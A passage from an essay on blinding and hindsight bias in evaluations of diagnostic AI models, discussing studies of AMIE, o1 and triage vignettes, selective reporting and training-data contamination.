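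GPT-6 Astra received the same instructions for a faulty copy as for the clean original, so the prompt could not reveal whether there was a flaw or where. Liu and Yang fixed the answer key and scoring rules before the first run, saved all replies before processing them, and used a program to score them. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on any one predictor always agreed, so the correlation between them (ρ) was 1 and the 72 runs counted as 72 / (1 + 2 × 1) = 24 independent results.

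The clean predictors served as a control. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on them, a tendency that a test with only faulty predictors could have missed. A test of diagnosis likewise needs to include patients with nothing seriously wrong.

Before the first run, Liu and Yang found that when one of the model's queries failed, the error message exposed the part of the program that added the flaw. They fixed this, then checked every query for attempts to look inside the program. But their knowledge of the answers still affected the instructions, which asked for the same three kinds of flaw they had planted. As they acknowledge, the test doesn't show what the model would find without being told what kinds of flaw to look for.

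Other studies hide who gave an answer but not what the right answer is. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, with 20 primary care physicians. Actors playing patients in 159 scenarios chatted by text with AMIE and with a physician, in random order, without being told which was which. Specialists then rated both consultations, also without knowing which was AMIE's, and preferred AMIE on 30 of 32 measures.

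The specialists could see the true diagnosis while they rated the consultations. AMIE reached the right diagnosis more often than the physicians, so outcome bias could explain some of its higher ratings on other measures, such as the quality of its questions. The actors could also have given hints. They worked from scenarios with a known diagnosis, and they included medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, many of whom could probably have guessed the diagnosis. Any hints seem to have helped AMIE and the physicians about equally, because AMIE diagnosed about as well from the physicians' conversations as from its own. Hints may therefore have distorted the comparison less than the absolute accuracy figures.

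Hiding whether a person or a program is responding is harder outside text chat. A later study of AMIE in video calls, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), reports being only partially blinded, perhaps because an actor can tell the two apart on a video call.

The emergency-room test also hid the source of each answer. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 76 patients. OpenAI's o1 model and two physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses from the same notes. The table shows the percentage of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

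| Notes available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's triage notes | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Emergency physician's notes | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Notes on admission | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

This is some of the best evidence that a model can diagnose well from notes that staff wrote during the visit. The triage notes included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis, but the nurse didn't know how the case would end, and the physicians saw that diagnosis too.

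The two physicians who graded the lists had also set the final diagnoses. Their knowing the answers is a smaller problem than in the AMIE consultations, because they graded only whether a list was correct, which requires the key. To check the blinding, they guessed whether each list came from a person or a model. One correctly identified the source of 15.2% of lists and answered "can't tell" for 83.6%. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues count this as successful blinding. But if both figures are shares of all the lists, this grader guessed on only 16.4% and was right more than nine times out of ten. The source was apparently recognisable in about a sixth of the lists, enough to affect a close comparison. The other grader guessed on 5.6% and got little more than half of those right.

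Evaluators can also generate case texts from data that contain no diagnosis. For *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (2026), Seidel, Steiger and colleagues sampled 50,000 of 3.2 million assessments by Germany's medical on-call service, in which patients answer a fixed series of questions. They sorted the sampled assessments into groups with similar answers and built one typical set of answers for each of 514 groups. A language model then turned each set into a vignette. The sorting program did not receive the urgency rating that the triage software had given each patient.

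Each vignette also has a weight that reflects how many assessments it represents. If a model misjudged vignettes representing 3% of the assessments, for example, one could estimate how many callers that would affect in a year. Compared with the population, the set overrepresents women by 13.5% and people aged 14 to 49 by 8.0%.

These vignettes can test whether a model judges urgency well, but not whether it identifies the disease, because nobody recorded what the callers turned out to have. They are also more complete than real assessments, with 4.3 more answered questions on average, because Seidel and colleagues favoured sets with many answers. Medical experts still have to review and refine the texts, and they should do so without seeing the intended urgency, because knowing it may reintroduce hindsight.

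### Tests whose answer nobody knew

Evaluators can also test a model on patients whom nobody has diagnosed yet. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The patients described their own symptoms and AMIE chose its own questions, so hindsight could not influence the case description, the questions or the replies. Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed each chart and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included it for 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and its first suggestion matched it for 56%.

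However, the clinic's doctors received a transcript of the chat, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, before they saw the patient. If a doctor adopted a suggestion from the list and wrote it in the chart, the reviewers could have accepted it as the final diagnosis, and AMIE would have been scored against its own suggestion. In 57% of cases, doctors who had read the transcript thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. AMIE's accuracy also tended to be higher among the 52 patients whose diagnosis no test had confirmed. This circularity could explain the difference, or those patients may have had common, mild conditions that were easy to recognise.

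To blind the doctor, researchers could seal the model's list until the doctor has recorded a diagnosis. This could delay help in an emergency, so a physician would still have to watch the conversations and be able to intervene, as one did throughout this study.

Open problems in mathematics exclude hindsight even more completely, because nobody has an answer to steer the model with. If the model writes its proof in the proof assistant Lean, a program can check it without a reference solution. Experts might still suggest methods or reject weak attempts, but they would be using ordinary expertise rather than knowledge of the answer.

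But tests on open problems can still be reported selectively. If a company tries 100 open problems and announces the four that its model solves, the 96 failures don't make those four proofs any less valid. However, readers of the announcements cannot tell that the success rate is 4%. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the list of problems in advance and reporting every attempt. The organisers of *First Proof* did much the same in their second round.

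Selection can affect patient studies too. During the clinic study, patients made 1,452 urgent care appointments, but only 114 people began a chat with AMIE. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues registered their plan in advance and reported what happened to those who dropped out, so readers can at least see how selective the sample was. The participants were younger than the clinic's urgent care patients as a whole, and all had a laptop or desktop computer.

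### Costs and limits

Many patients never receive a certain diagnosis. More than half of those in the clinic study had only a presumptive one, which could be wrong. Excluding such patients makes the answer key more reliable but the test easier. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, for example, emergency physicians in Beijing proposed 73 cases, and the researchers excluded five because the final diagnosis was unconfirmed and eight because the clinical information was insufficient. Selecting patients by whether their diagnosis was eventually confirmed relies on hindsight, even if the people writing the prompts don't know the diagnoses. A better approach is to keep all the patients and report accuracy separately for confirmed and presumptive diagnoses.

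Blind prompts will also omit important facts. A writer who doesn't suspect Addison's disease may leave out the salt craving, and the model will fail on a patient it could have diagnosed from the full record. That result is realistic for a doctor using a chatbot, but it underestimates the model's diagnostic ability. Running the model on the whole saved record as well would show how much the blind summary reduced its accuracy. Neither the summary nor the record can include what nobody wrote down, such as how ill the patient looked.

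Privacy rules can restrict which models a hospital may test on its records, as they did for Zhu and colleagues. Groups that cannot afford dozens of physicians can still follow these researchers' recommendation to report a model's accuracy on the information available when the patient presented, next to its benchmark score.

Blinding the people in a test does not prevent training-data contamination, since a model may recognise a published case even from a blind prompt. The Beijing researchers guarded against this by using hospital cases, all but one of which had never appeared online, but the physicians who selected them knew the diagnoses. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues checked for contamination in a separate experiment with 143 published cases. The o1-preview model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases published before its training cutoff and 73.5% of those published later, a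 difference that could easily be chance. Those percentages imply that only 34 cases were published after the cutoff, too few to rule out a modest effect. Organisers can avoid the problem by testing the model on patients who arrive after its training has ended, before their cases are published.
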